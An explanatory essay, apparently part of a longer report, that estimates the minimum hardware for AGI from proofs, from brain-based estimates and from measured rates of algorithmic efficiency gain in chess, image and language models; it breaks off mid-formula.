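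Some knowledge takes up little space because it follows from a rule. A program doesn't have to store the product of every pair of numbers if it can multiply. But no rule produces the names of your classmates or the dates of battles, so a machine has to store them unless it can look them up.

For some tasks, we can prove a minimum amount of memory. Suppose a machine must answer a billion yes-or-no questions whose answers follow no pattern. There are 2^1,000,000,000 possible sets of answers, and the machine needs a different memory state for each set it might have to give. A memory of *M* bits has only 2^*M* states, so the machine needs at least a billion bits, however good its algorithm is.

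We can't prove how much of this knowledge general intelligence requires. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes estimates how much a person learns. He supposes that at least a tenth of the cortex mainly stores things that a 2022 language model also contained, such as grammar, vocabulary and celebrity gossip. From the size of such models, he guesses that this would compress to about 10^10 bits, which suggests 10^11 bits, or about 10 gigabytes, for the whole cortex. He checks this by working out that a person would have to permanently store 100 bits every second for 25 years, which seems rather high to him.

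The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, so each would hold only a thousandth of a bit on average. Byrnes attributes this low figure partly to duplicated learning. The visual cortex contains perhaps hundreds of thousands of small patches, each handling a tiny part of the field of view, and each presumably has to learn to detect edges for itself. An artificial network can learn this once and use the same numbers everywhere. But the visual cortex is only 18% of the cortex, and he has no equally neat explanation for the rest. He also notes that synapses calculate as well as store information, so if a thousand different calculations use one fact, the brain may need a thousand synapses for it.

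A reader objected that this reasoning is circular because it estimates the capacity needed for human-level language by assuming that a 2022 language model already held everything necessary. Byrnes's 2024 corrections raised his limit to about 10^12 bits and allowed for spare capacity during learning. He thinks the need for spare capacity explains why training a large model and then compressing it works better than training a small one from the start. If he is right, an AGI could need far less memory to run than to train.

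Another reader, who works on chips for running AI models, thought memory would be a much tighter constraint than arithmetic. He assumed 68 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and one byte per connection. He calculated that about 48 data-centre cards could do the arithmetic, even allowing generously for inefficiency, but that storing the 68 terabytes of connections would take about 960. Byrnes replied that a program needn't store one number for each synapse, and that existing models for language, speech, movement and image recognition used between 100 and 100,000 times less memory than that. Those models show that some impressive abilities need little memory, but none of them was an AGI, so all such abilities together might still need a lot.

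Only some of the memory needs to be fast. Byrnes imagines someone who doesn't notice that a painting resembles a drawing from eighth grade until a friend mentions the drawing. If the brain searched all its knowledge several times a second, the person would have noticed the resemblance without help. He concludes that most of what a person knows is dormant at any moment. A machine built the same way could keep most of its knowledge on a slow disk and load only what it needed at the moment, as long as it had a good way to find the right pieces.

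### Why a universal learner can't be simple

A machine also has to store the program that does the learning. You might hope for a very short program that could learn anything, given enough data. Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008) outline results indicating that there is "no hope" for a practical program that can learn all computable data. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, had already proved a more exact limit in 2006, which he set out in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*

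Legg considered programs that read an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and predict each digit before reading it. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The complexity of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. For example, a program needs only a few instructions to print 010101 forever, but a program that prints a million random digits normally has to contain them.

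His proof begins with any predictor, *p*. We can write another program that runs *p*, finds out which digit it expects next, and prints the other one. The predictor gets every digit of this sequence wrong. But the new program is only slightly longer than *p*, since it consists of *p* and an instruction to reverse its answers. Every simple predictor therefore fails on some simple sequence. If *p* can learn *every* sequence with a complexity of up to *n* bits, the sequence it fails on must be more complex than that, and so

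length of *p* > *n* − *c*,

where *c* is a fixed number that doesn't depend on *n*.

This holds even with unlimited time, memory and data. Legg also showed that a predictor needs to be only slightly longer than *n* bits to achieve this, because it can run all programs of up to *n* bits in parallel and follow one that agrees with the data so far. That predictor closely resembles the universal searches above and is just as impractical.

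The theorem rules out a tiny program that can learn everything, but it sets no definite minimum for AGI, because an AGI doesn't have to learn every sequence up to some level of complexity, which people can't do either. A simple predictor can also learn some sequences far more complex than itself. If a sequence begins with a million random digits and then continues with zeros forever, a program that always predicts zero will be right every time after the first million digits. The minimum length of the learning program therefore depends on how varied the patterns are that an AGI would meet in practice, and nobody knows what that length is. For comparison, the human genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, or less than a gigabyte for the whole body, including the brain.

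We also can't count on mathematics to find the most powerful predictors. Legg shows that beyond a moderate level of complexity, his analysis runs into Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

### Could a 1982 chip be enough?

Yudkowsky has made some of the boldest claims about how little hardware could be enough. In a conversation that Byrnes quotes, he said a superintelligence could probably run human-level intelligence at human speed on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982, though perhaps with less fine motor control. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if human programmers eventually got AGI to run on a home computer from 1995, but he didn't know whether getting close to that would take them a hundred years or a thousand. Byrnes knows of no written argument for either claim.

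A fast 286 ran at 12.5 megahertz and took 7 clock cycles to add two whole numbers, so it could do about 1.8 million additions a second. The lowest mechanistic estimate for the brain is more than five million times higher. The claim about the 286 is specific enough to check against the chip's data sheet, unlike claims about the brain's inefficiency.

The main objection concerns vision. A program that watches the world through a camera has to do at least a few operations on every pixel of every frame, and some forum users argued that this alone is too much for a 286. One of them worked through the example of catching a ball thrown from 10 to 15 feet away. He assumed a small grey picture of 320 by 240 pixels and a very simple filter that does nine multiplications and nine additions per pixel. A multiplication takes 13 cycles, so the total is

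76,800 pixels × (9 × 13 + 9 × 7) cycles ≈ 13.8 million cycles,

or 1.1 seconds per picture. Working out the ball's path takes at least three pictures. By the time the chip had processed them, the ball would have landed.

An engineer who had written such vision programs replied that they don't need to examine every pixel. A program can look at one pixel in sixteen until it finds something interesting, then examine only the area around it in later frames. He had used this trick to speed up his own code from 8 frames a second, using all of the processor, to 30 frames a second using 5% of it. Human vision works in a similar way, since the eye sees sharply only in a small area at the centre. Here is what sampling does to the calculation, using the same filter:

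| Picture | Pixels examined | Time on a 12.5 MHz 286 | Pictures per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel | 76,800 | 1.1 seconds | 0.9 |
| One pixel in 16 | 4,800 | 0.07 seconds | 14 |

The pixel arithmetic rules out only one way of seeing with a 286. But even with sampling, this simple filter would use all of the chip's time at 14 pictures a second, leaving none for recognising objects or deciding what to do. Such a machine seems unlikely to match human vision.

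An AGI could also do without vision. Blind people have general intelligence, and many of the tasks in a definition of AGI involve only language. Someone who reads 300 words a minute takes in about 30 characters a second, and a 286 could keep up with that while spending around 400,000 cycles on each character.

Memory is a more serious problem. A 286 can address at most 16 megabytes, and Byrnes suspects the world is too complicated for a machine to manage with so little stored knowledge. His first estimate of how much a person stores is more than 600 times that limit, and his revised estimate is more than 6,000 times. A program could in principle store less and recompute things as needed, but he thinks a 286 is too slow for that. A disk could hold more, but reading from it would slow the program down.

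The claim about a 1995 computer is easier to defend. A good one ran at about 100 megahertz, eight times the speed of the 286, and had a disk of up to about a gigabyte, which is still only a tenth of Byrnes's first estimate. Yudkowsky's claim could be true if general intelligence doesn't require most of what people know, or if the machine can look things up elsewhere. Nobody has disproved it, but there is no positive evidence for it. Byrnes doesn't pursue the question because the consequences for regulation would be much the same if a gaming PC from 2023 were enough.

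### Whether learning is too hard in principle

Complexity theory, the study of how the work a problem requires grows with its size, is one place to look for a higher minimum. The travelling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10^16 routes, and each additional city multiplies that number. Some methods are better than trying every route, but no known method is fast on every map.

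The problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also give a fast method for a huge family of other problems whose solutions are quick to check. "Fast" here means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proven this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP. Even if it is true, NP-hardness only rules out a method that is fast in the worst case as problems grow without limit.

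In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable in this sense. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect records of what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, present or future. She must find a program below a certain size that behaves like a person slightly more often than chance, though she needn't succeed on every attempt. If 10 of 1,000 possible actions in a situation would be human-like, a random choice is right 1% of the time, and her program has to do only slightly better.

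Their proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had shown to be intractable. You receive examples from some source, each with an input and a yes-or-no answer. You know that either a short, efficient program predicts the answers perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and you have to find out which. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, you could run it on the examples and test the resulting program on new ones. If that program did noticeably better than chance, you would know that the perfect program exists. Her method would therefore solve a problem that is supposed to be intractable, so she can't have one.

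Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that differs from people in an enormous number of situations, however convincing it seems. They conclude the same about abilities such as language and reasoning, because people can use these in an unlimited range of situations. Van Rooij and Guest discuss the dangers of mixing AI with psychology again in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

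Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, found a gap in the proof. The proof requires a method that can learn from *any* source of examples, including the strange ones in Perfect-vs-Chance, but Dr. Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour. Human behaviour is highly structured, since chess players' moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. Photographs are structured too, and don't look like random dots. A method might learn from such data even if it fails on arbitrary data. If the theorem is only about arbitrary data, it shows only that some things can't be learned efficiently, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

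Guerzhoy argues that something must be wrong with the proof by replacing "AGI" in it with recognising the pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. By the same mathematics, this task would be intractable too, yet a neural network learned to do it in 2012. Such networks succeed partly because of their inductive bias, a built-in tendency to learn some patterns before others, which happens to suit photographs.

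He considers whether a narrower claim could save the proof. People can follow step-by-step procedures, and some of these may be impossible to learn from examples. For instance, no learner could predict messages encrypted with a secret random key. But that doesn't show that ordinary behaviour is hard to learn, and people usually need pen and paper for complicated procedures, so the data might include their intermediate steps.

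Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands. The objection doesn't show that learning human-like behaviour is easy, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. Even a correct version of the theorem would limit only the discovery and training of such a program, because van Rooij and colleagues allow the finished program to run efficiently.

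Others have used complexity theory to argue more loosely that AI will hit a wall. The writer Gwern replies to two of them, the technologists Ramez Naam and Nathan Myhrvold, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Most of his replies are ways of avoiding the worst case:

- Typical cases are often much easier. Programs have found the best possible route for a travelling salesman problem with 85,900 cities.
- A nearly perfect answer is usually good enough. By 2007, researchers had a world tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible.
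- A program can use random choices, or specialise in the kind of data it will actually receive.
- People can change the problem. A warehouse robot doesn't need excellent vision if there are barcodes on the floor.

Complexity theory also leaves out constant factors. As problems grow, two programs can slow down at the same rate even though one is always a thousand times faster, so we can't use a hardness result to work out how many FLOP/s a machine needs. Myhrvold's own examples of what AI can do, chess and Go, are hard in the theoretical sense, and machines beat people at both. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that machines wouldn't have to solve every hard problem quickly to defeat humanity, because they would only need better rules of thumb than ours.

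These replies don't show that AGI needs little hardware. Gwern notes that the last fraction of a percentage point can take enormous amounts of computation, and one of his answers to complexity is to use more computers. But human brains face the same limits on hard problems and are still generally intelligent, so worst-case hardness is no reason to think that running an AGI takes more than brain-scale compute.

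### From proofs to estimates

The proven limits are far below the estimates based on the brain:

| Resource | What is proven | What people estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Computation to run an AGI | Enough to read the input it needs and produce an answer, at most a few dozen operations a second for text | 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s to match the brain |
| Memory for knowledge | One bit for each bit of knowledge that can't be compressed or looked up | 10^11 to 10^12 bits (Byrnes), or nearly 10^15 at one byte per synapse |
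| Length of the learning program | About *n* bits to learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* | Unknown, since nobody knows what *n* an AGI would need, if any |
| Computation to train an AGI | Enough to read the training data | 6 × 10^23 FLOP for a twenty-year upbringing at 10^15 FLOP/s |

The Landauer limit doesn't raise the minimum in the first row, because it restricts how much a machine can compute with a given amount of energy, not how much computation a task requires.

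The proven minimum for computation is at least a hundred billion times lower than the lowest mechanistic estimate for the brain. This doesn't mean AGI could run on almost nothing, because computer scientists find it extremely hard to prove that a practical problem takes much more work than reading the input, even when decades of effort have produced no quick method. The real minimum could be anywhere in that gap, or even within the range of estimates for the brain.

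Memory is easier to reason about because the proof gives a minimum amount once we know how much an AGI must remember. If Byrnes's lower figure of 10^11 bits is about right, that would rule out the 286 and the typical home computer of 1995, unless they could fetch knowledge from elsewhere. An ordinary modern phone can store several times that much, so this minimum wouldn't rule it out.

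## How much hardware better algorithms have saved

Mathematical proofs put almost no lower limit on the hardware AGI would need. Past AI systems are more informative, because researchers can compare how much computation older and newer methods need to reach the same result.

### The exchange between hardware and algorithms

A graph can show the amount of hardware on the horizontal axis and the quality of the algorithm on the vertical axis, with each point representing a program running on a computer. Points with the same performance, such as the same chess rating, form an equal-performance curve. The curve slopes downwards because a better program needs less hardware to do equally well. A higher rating has its own curve, further from the corner where both hardware and algorithm are poor.

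This way of thinking, which Carlsmith found helpful, comes from AI Impacts' *How AI timelines are estimated*. Its example is two programs that play the board game Go, a strong one called MoGo and a weak one called FatMan. Both choose moves by simulating how the game might continue. MoGo started with 64 simulations and FatMan with 1,024, and their ratings were recorded as the hardware for each was repeatedly doubled. You can use results like these to work out how many extra doublings the weak program needs to reach the strong one's rating.

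The human brain is one combination of hardware and software that produces human-level ability. AI Impacts argues that engineers could reach the same ability with a different combination, so the first human-level AI might easily use much more or much less hardware than the brain. Its *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) defines software as human-level if it uses hardware as efficiently as the brain does. A machine with less efficient software needs more hardware than the brain to reach human-level ability.

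Researchers measure these savings with the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed to match an old method's performance. If an old training method needs 10^25 FLOP to reach some test score and a new one needs 10^24, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 10. It would also take the model well below the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP without making it less capable.

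A developer can use a gain in algorithmic efficiency to build a better model instead of a cheaper one. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference date. If a new method is ten times as efficient as the old one, a developer who trains a model with 10^25 FLOP has an effective compute of 10^26 FLOP, and the model should match what the old method would have produced with ten times the hardware.

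That last step assumes that the gain is still 10 for the larger model. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, avoid the assumption by defining the gain as a function of compute, *f*(*C*). Training with the new method on

*C* ÷ *f*(*C*)

If a new algorithm is *f* times as efficient as an old one, training with it on *C*/*f* FLOP matches training with the old one on *C* FLOP. Most published estimates treat *f* as a single number, although some gains are scale-dependent, meaning that they change with the amount of compute.

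Gains from separate improvements don't always multiply when the improvements are combined. Gundlach and colleagues measured several changes to language models separately, and multiplying the results predicted a 21.7-fold gain. When they combined the changes, the gain was only 7.9-fold. One likely reason is that two improvements can partly fix the same problem, so the second has less left to fix.

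### The early measurements

In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured how much training compute it took to match AlexNet, the neural network that made a breakthrough in recognising ImageNet photographs in 2012. By 2019, the amount had fallen by a factor of 44, or about 1.7 per year. Ajeya Cotra later used the result in a forecast of when AGI would arrive.

This design makes the comparison easy to understand because the task stays the same and only the amount of training changes. But it covers only one task, and AlexNet's accuracy was unimpressive by 2019. A method might also reach that accuracy with little computing power without being much better at harder problems.

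Ho, Besiroglu and others (2024) analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that algorithms had become about 22,000 times more efficient. Over roughly the same period, the physical compute used for training grew by a factor of about 10 million. Together, these gains increased effective compute by a factor of about 2 × 10^11, with most of the increase coming from hardware.

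This figure is less direct than the one for AlexNet. Nobody retrained hundreds of language models to the same score, so the researchers used statistics to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute. Developers tended to adopt both at once, which makes it hard to tell which one improved the model. Gundlach and colleagues report that Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could lower the estimate by about a factor of ten. Gundlach and colleagues themselves suspect that much of the gain exists only at large scale.

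Whitfill's correction has only a modest effect on the yearly rate. A 22,000-fold gain over eleven years is about 2.5 times a year, while a 2,200-fold gain is about 2 times a year. Because small differences in the yearly rate compound, two researchers can nearly agree about the speed of progress and still disagree tenfold about the total gain.

### Newer estimates

The most detailed recent estimate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which combined 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) to put all the models on one scale. A single benchmark can't compare old and new models well. New models often get nearly full marks within a year or two of a benchmark's release, after which it can't show further progress, and old models all score about zero on harder benchmarks.

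Their method estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. A model's predicted score is 50% when the two are equal, and it approaches 100% as capability rises above difficulty and 0% as it falls below. Because many models took several of the same benchmarks, the method can also compare two models that have none in common. GPT-4's estimated capability is 1.60, GPT-4.5's is 2.09 and GPT-5's is 2.65.

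The next step is to find out how much of a model's capability comes from compute. Ho and colleagues assume that

capability = *k* × ln(training FLOP) + *b*,

where *k* is the benefit of more compute and *b* is the quality of the algorithm. This is a formula for an equal-performance curve, since it tells you how far compute can fall when *b* rises and capability stays the same.

To find *k*, they needed models that differed in size but not in method. They used three families of Llama models from Meta, with four models in each, and got an average of 0.168. At that value, ten times the compute raises capability by about 0.39, slightly more than the gap between GPT-4 and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls each year by a factor of

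exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

The same rise in *b* can also make models more capable. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale is closely related to a model's time horizon, the time people take to do the tasks it can complete. By their formula, better algorithms would roughly triple the time horizon each year even if developers never increased their training compute.

The estimate of 6 depends heavily on which Llama family supplies the value of *k*:

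| Models used to find *k* | *k* | Yearly fall in compute, most capable models | Yearly fall in compute, best algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5 times (2 to 10) | 8 times (6 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4 times (1 to 10) | 4 times (3 to 6) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times (7 to 50) | 30 times (20 to 40) |

A low *k* means extra compute helps little, so the formula attributes more of the improvement to algorithms. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. Their overall range is 1 to 50 times a year, where 1 would mean that algorithms saved nothing.

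The last column follows the models with the highest *b* at each date instead of the most capable ones. A small model can use its compute very well and still be less capable than a huge one. The models with the highest *b* improved faster, by a factor of about 9 a year, with a range of 3 to 40.

Growth in training compute provides a rough check on the central estimate. The best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year. If algorithms account for 0.30 of that, the other 0.25 would require compute to grow about 4.5 times a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the training compute of the largest models has grown about 5 times a year. It puts the efficiency gain at 2 to 6 times a year, so effective compute would be growing 10 to 30 times a year.

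Others have measured much faster progress. Barnett cites estimates ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The highest are for catch-up progress, which is how quickly developers find ways to use less computing power to match a level that somebody has already reached. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that Yudkowsky co-founded, estimated catch-up progress at 16-fold to 60-fold a year.

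Here is how long each rate would take to cut the compute for a fixed level of performance a thousandfold:

| Estimate | Yearly fall in training compute | Time for a thousandfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Matching AlexNet, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7 times | 13 years |
| Language models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.5 times | 7.6 years |
| The same, with Whitfill's correction | 2 times | 10 years |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 times | 4 to 10 years |
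| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6 times | 4 years |
| Ho and colleagues, best algorithms | 9 times | 3 years |
| Catch-up progress | 16 to 60 times | 1.7 to 2.5 years |

A thousandfold fall would cut a training run from 10^25 FLOP to 10^22. At peak speed, a GeForce RTX 5090 gaming card could do the arithmetic in about three years instead of 3,000. Whether this is likely by the end of the decade or only later depends on which row of the table applies and whether the trend continues.

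### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Methods for building the best possible model improve at a different speed from methods for matching last year's quality at the lowest cost.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) uses scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, to separate the effects of compute, methods shared across the industry, and methods particular to one company on each model's performance. The training compute of the top-scoring models rose nearly 5,000-fold over the period studied. That was far more than the estimated contribution of either kind of method, so these models' better scores came mostly from more hardware.

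The smallest models that could reach a given score show the opposite pattern. The compute they needed fell rapidly, and methods explained much more of their performance. In one comparison, the later model used less compute than the earlier one but scored slightly higher, 18.0% against 16.6%. Both scores are very low, since most questions on the test have ten possible answers and guessing would get about 10% right. The comparison shows that developers have become much better at making low-compute models that do slightly better than chance, which may be of little use for estimating how much compute an expert-level model needs.

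Catch-up progress probably also looks fast because the first model to reach a level is seldom an efficient one. Its developers are trying to beat their competitors to it, and they often don't know how much training will be enough. Later teams know the level is attainable and can aim for it directly. Estimates based on the smallest successful model at each point will also include any lucky or unusually specialised ones.

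Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate the answers of a larger one, makes the fall in compute look even larger. Suppose the large model took 10^25 FLOP to train and the small one takes 10^23 to reach nearly the same score. If you count only the small model, training seems to take 100 times less computation. But someone had to train the large model first, so the whole process took slightly more computation than training the large model alone.

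Ho and colleagues removed distilled models from their estimate for this reason. They note that synthetic data, which is training material written by other AI models, can hide computation in the same way. Models trained in either way are poor evidence of how much computation it takes to reach a level of capability for the first time. But a regulator who wants to know how soon a small group could copy an existing system should include them, because the large model already exists and may be available to learn from.

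The choice of benchmark also affects estimates of the saving. A single capability score can't represent every kind of ability, and companies seem to aim for different ones. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, than its overall capability predicted, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Someone who measured progress only by programming tests could mistake specialisation in programming for a general saving in compute.

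Combining many benchmarks reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Ho and colleagues note that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that some of its benchmarks contain many errors. A developer who trains heavily on material like the tests will also appear to have found a more efficient algorithm.

Given these differences, a reasonable estimate for frontier models is an efficiency gain of 2 to 10 times a year, with higher rates for reproducing a known level of performance. Even this range could be wrong because *k* is uncertain.

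### Running a finished system

All the rates so far are for training compute. A better algorithm can also reduce running compute, but not necessarily by the same factor.

Chess has the longest record of such savings. In 1997, IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, the forum user hippke found that today's Stockfish program would reach the same rating on a 486-DX4-100, a 100-megahertz processor from 1994. That is about the speed of the 1995 home computer that Yudkowsky thought might eventually run AGI. Ordinary hardware that could match Deep Blue therefore existed three years before Deep Blue won, and only the program was missing. This is an example of a computing overhang, in which far more hardware exists than a newly found algorithm needs.

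Overall, hippke estimates that modern chess algorithms need about a hundredth of the computation of older ones, a saving equal to about ten years of hardware progress. But chess programs based on neural networks lose more of their strength on slow hardware than classical programs do. Which program is better can therefore depend on the computer, so you can't always rank algorithms without specifying how much hardware they will have.

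We can estimate how better algorithms affect the compute needed to run a language model from how developers choose the model's size. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter for each training token, and running the model takes roughly 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. Gundlach and colleagues describe research which found that, as training compute grows, it is best to increase parameters and training data in equal proportion. A hundredfold increase in training compute would then mean ten times the parameters and ten times the data.

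This also works in reverse. If a better algorithm cuts training compute by a factor of 100 and the balance between parameters and data stays the same, the model has a tenth of the parameters and takes a tenth of the computation to run. The saving in running compute is the square root of the saving in training compute:

| Yearly fall in training compute | Yearly fall in running compute | Fall in running compute after five years |
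|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 6 times |
| 6 times | 2.4 times | 90 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 240 times |

A model with fewer parameters also needs less memory, which helps it fit on a gaming card.

Developers don't have to follow this rule of thumb. They can train a smaller model on more data than it recommends. Training then takes more computation than necessary for that level of performance, but each answer takes less, which is worthwhile if the model will answer billions of questions. When Cannell compared GPT-3 with the brain's language areas, he thought its developers had already made this kind of tradeoff.

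Companies publish their prices more often than their models' sizes, but the price of an answer is only a rough measure of running compute because prices also fall when hardware gets cheaper. In 2017, AI Impacts estimated that a given amount of computing power was becoming ten times cheaper every 10 to 16 years, which means a dollar bought about 15 to 26% more computing each year. If the price of an equally good answer falls tenfold in a year while a dollar buys 25% more computing, cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 1.25, leaving a factor of 8. Some of that may come from better algorithms, but the company may also have accepted a lower profit or kept its chips busier.

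### More computation for each answer

Developers can also do the reverse and use more compute when running a system to get better results from the same training. The Go programs do this when they simulate more continuations before each move. Reasoning models, which became common in late 2024, do it by writing long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Other systems produce many answers and choose among them. Even the tiny Sudoku network described earlier made less than a quarter as many errors when it ran for eight times as many rounds.

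Whether this saves computation overall depends on how much the system is used. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one model needs 10^25 FLOP to train and 10^14 for each answer. Another is just as good but needs only 10^24 to train and 10^16 for each answer, because it reasons at length. The second model saves 9 × 10^24 FLOP in training but uses about 10^16 more per answer, so the saving is gone after roughly 900 million answers. It would therefore use less computation overall for a laboratory with a million hard questions, but more for a company with a popular chatbot.

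Doing more computation per answer may reduce the hardware needed to train an AGI but increase the hardware needed to run it. A system that does 100 times as much computation per answer needs 100 times as much hardware to answer as quickly. With less hardware it would take longer, which might be fine for proving a theorem but not for holding a conversation.

Reasoning also complicates measurements of algorithmic progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats GPT-5 as more efficient than GPT-4.5 because it does better on a range of benchmarks even though OpenAI probably used less compute to train it. On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 is 0.56 units ahead. With their average *k*, older methods would have needed about 28 times more training compute to close that gap. But GPT-5's score is for its "high" setting, which lets it reason for a long time, whereas GPT-4.5 answers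 without reasoning first. Some of the apparent saving in training compute is therefore offset by the extra compute used each time someone runs the model.

In the data that Ho and colleagues used, every model that set a new capability record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Progress at the frontier also seems to have sped up in 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units of capability per year. They estimate that the change came around April, several months before reasoning models appeared, so reasoning can't be the whole explanation. The acceleration may not be real, since the same test detected one in 38% of simulations that had none.

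The learning methods behind reasoning models are an algorithmic advance, because earlier models gained much less from extra computing time when answering. But a measurement that counts only training FLOP leaves out that extra computation, so it will overstate how much hardware the advance saved.

### Levels nobody has reached

To measure a saving, you need to know how much computation the older method used to reach the same level. No such figure exists for AGI, at least by any definition that researchers agree on. If we knew that today's methods could produce AGI with a certain amount of training compute, we could divide that amount by 6 for each year of progress. Without that starting point, the rate is little help in estimating how much compute AGI would need.

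If better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed by a factor of 6 each year, they will cut it by a factor of about 8,000 in five years. If training an AGI with today's methods would take 10^28 FLOP, it would then take about 10^24, which Meta's Prometheus data centre could do in a quarter of an hour at peak speed. If it would take 10^35 FLOP today, it would then take about 10^31, or nearly three centuries on Prometheus at the same speed. This calculation doesn't apply if today's methods can't produce AGI with any amount of compute.

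Better algorithms have helped each time AI has reached a new level. In Ho and colleagues' central estimate, they account for over half of the yearly gain in capability among the best models. This makes frontier estimates more relevant to AGI than catch-up estimates. But frontier estimates depend on a guess about what older methods would have done with more compute. Nobody trained a model by GPT-4.5's method with 28 times the compute to see whether it would match GPT-5. The 28-fold figure comes from extending a line fitted to a few Llama models, and the trend may not stay straight.

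We also don't know how far extra hardware can make up for a worse algorithm at the human level. AI Impacts' *Effect of marginal hardware on artificial general intelligence* (2017) considers what would happen if doubling the hardware added 20 IQ points. A machine at IQ 60 would then need only four times as much hardware to reach the human average, so hardware could make up for a mediocre algorithm quite easily. If each doubling added 2 points, the machine would need about a million times as much, and a better algorithm would be the only realistic way forward. AI Impacts had not investigated which is closer to the truth, and we can't tell from the record of existing models, because their benchmark scores aren't IQ scores.

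Past savings are better evidence about what happens after the first AGI exists than about what the first one will need. In chess, image recognition and language, the first system to reach a given level used far more computation than later ones needed. If AGI follows the same pattern, the hardware that trains or runs the first one will be a poor guide to the minimum. If better algorithms then reduced the compute needed to train an equally capable system by even 10 times a year, it would fall a thousandfold in three years.

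## Whether better algorithms themselves depend on hardware

Even if better algorithms keep cutting the computation AGI needs, they may not replace most of the hardware, because they may depend on hardware themselves. An algorithm may save a lot of computation only in very large training runs, so it would do little for a developer with modest hardware. Researchers may also need large experiments to find better algorithms, in which case a shortage of hardware would slow their discovery.

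### Taking a small model apart

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the individual inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain that Ho, Besiroglu and others had estimated for language models. They began with ablation, removing or replacing one part of a system to see how much worse it gets. They tested a Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, using the 2017 design behind nearly all of today's language models. They measured how much compute each altered version needed to reach the same loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text.

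| Improvement | Saving in training compute |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers inside the network before each block of layers instead of after it | 1.87 times |
| AdamW, a newer method of adjusting the parameters, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 times |
| Rotary encoding, a better way to represent word order | 1.44 times |
| SwiGLU, a different operation inside each layer | 1.17 times |
| Different schedules for the size of each adjustment | under 1.05 times |

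Because such savings overlap, undoing four improvements at once raised the compute needed by a factor of only 1.33, while multiplying their separate effects would predict 3.55. The team compares this to a modern car with a Model T engine, which might run worse than a Model T because the engine doesn't suit the other parts.

Together, the changes they tested cut the computing power needed by less than a factor of 10 at this scale. These changes include the switch to Transformers from LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), an older design that reads text one token at a time. Adding other researchers' estimates for better training data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and networks that use only some of their parts for each token brings the total to about 76. This leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

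### Why a gain can grow with compute

The missing factor may exist only in larger training runs. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of similar sizes, and found the lowest loss each design reached with a given amount of compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach one loss threshold and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. They estimated that it would need about 77 times as much at the scale of compute developers were using in 2017.

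The gap widens because the two designs improve at different rates. Some loss is unavoidable, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Above that minimum, the loss of each design falls as a power of the training compute *C*:

old design: loss = *a* × *C*^(−*α*)

new design: loss = *b* × *C*^(−*β*)

To find the saving, suppose the old design uses *C* FLOP and the new one reaches the same loss with *C*′ FLOP. Setting the two losses equal and solving for *C*′ gives

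*C*′ = (*b*/*a*)^(1/*β*) × *C*^(*α*/*β*).

The compute-equivalent gain is *C* divided by *C*′, or

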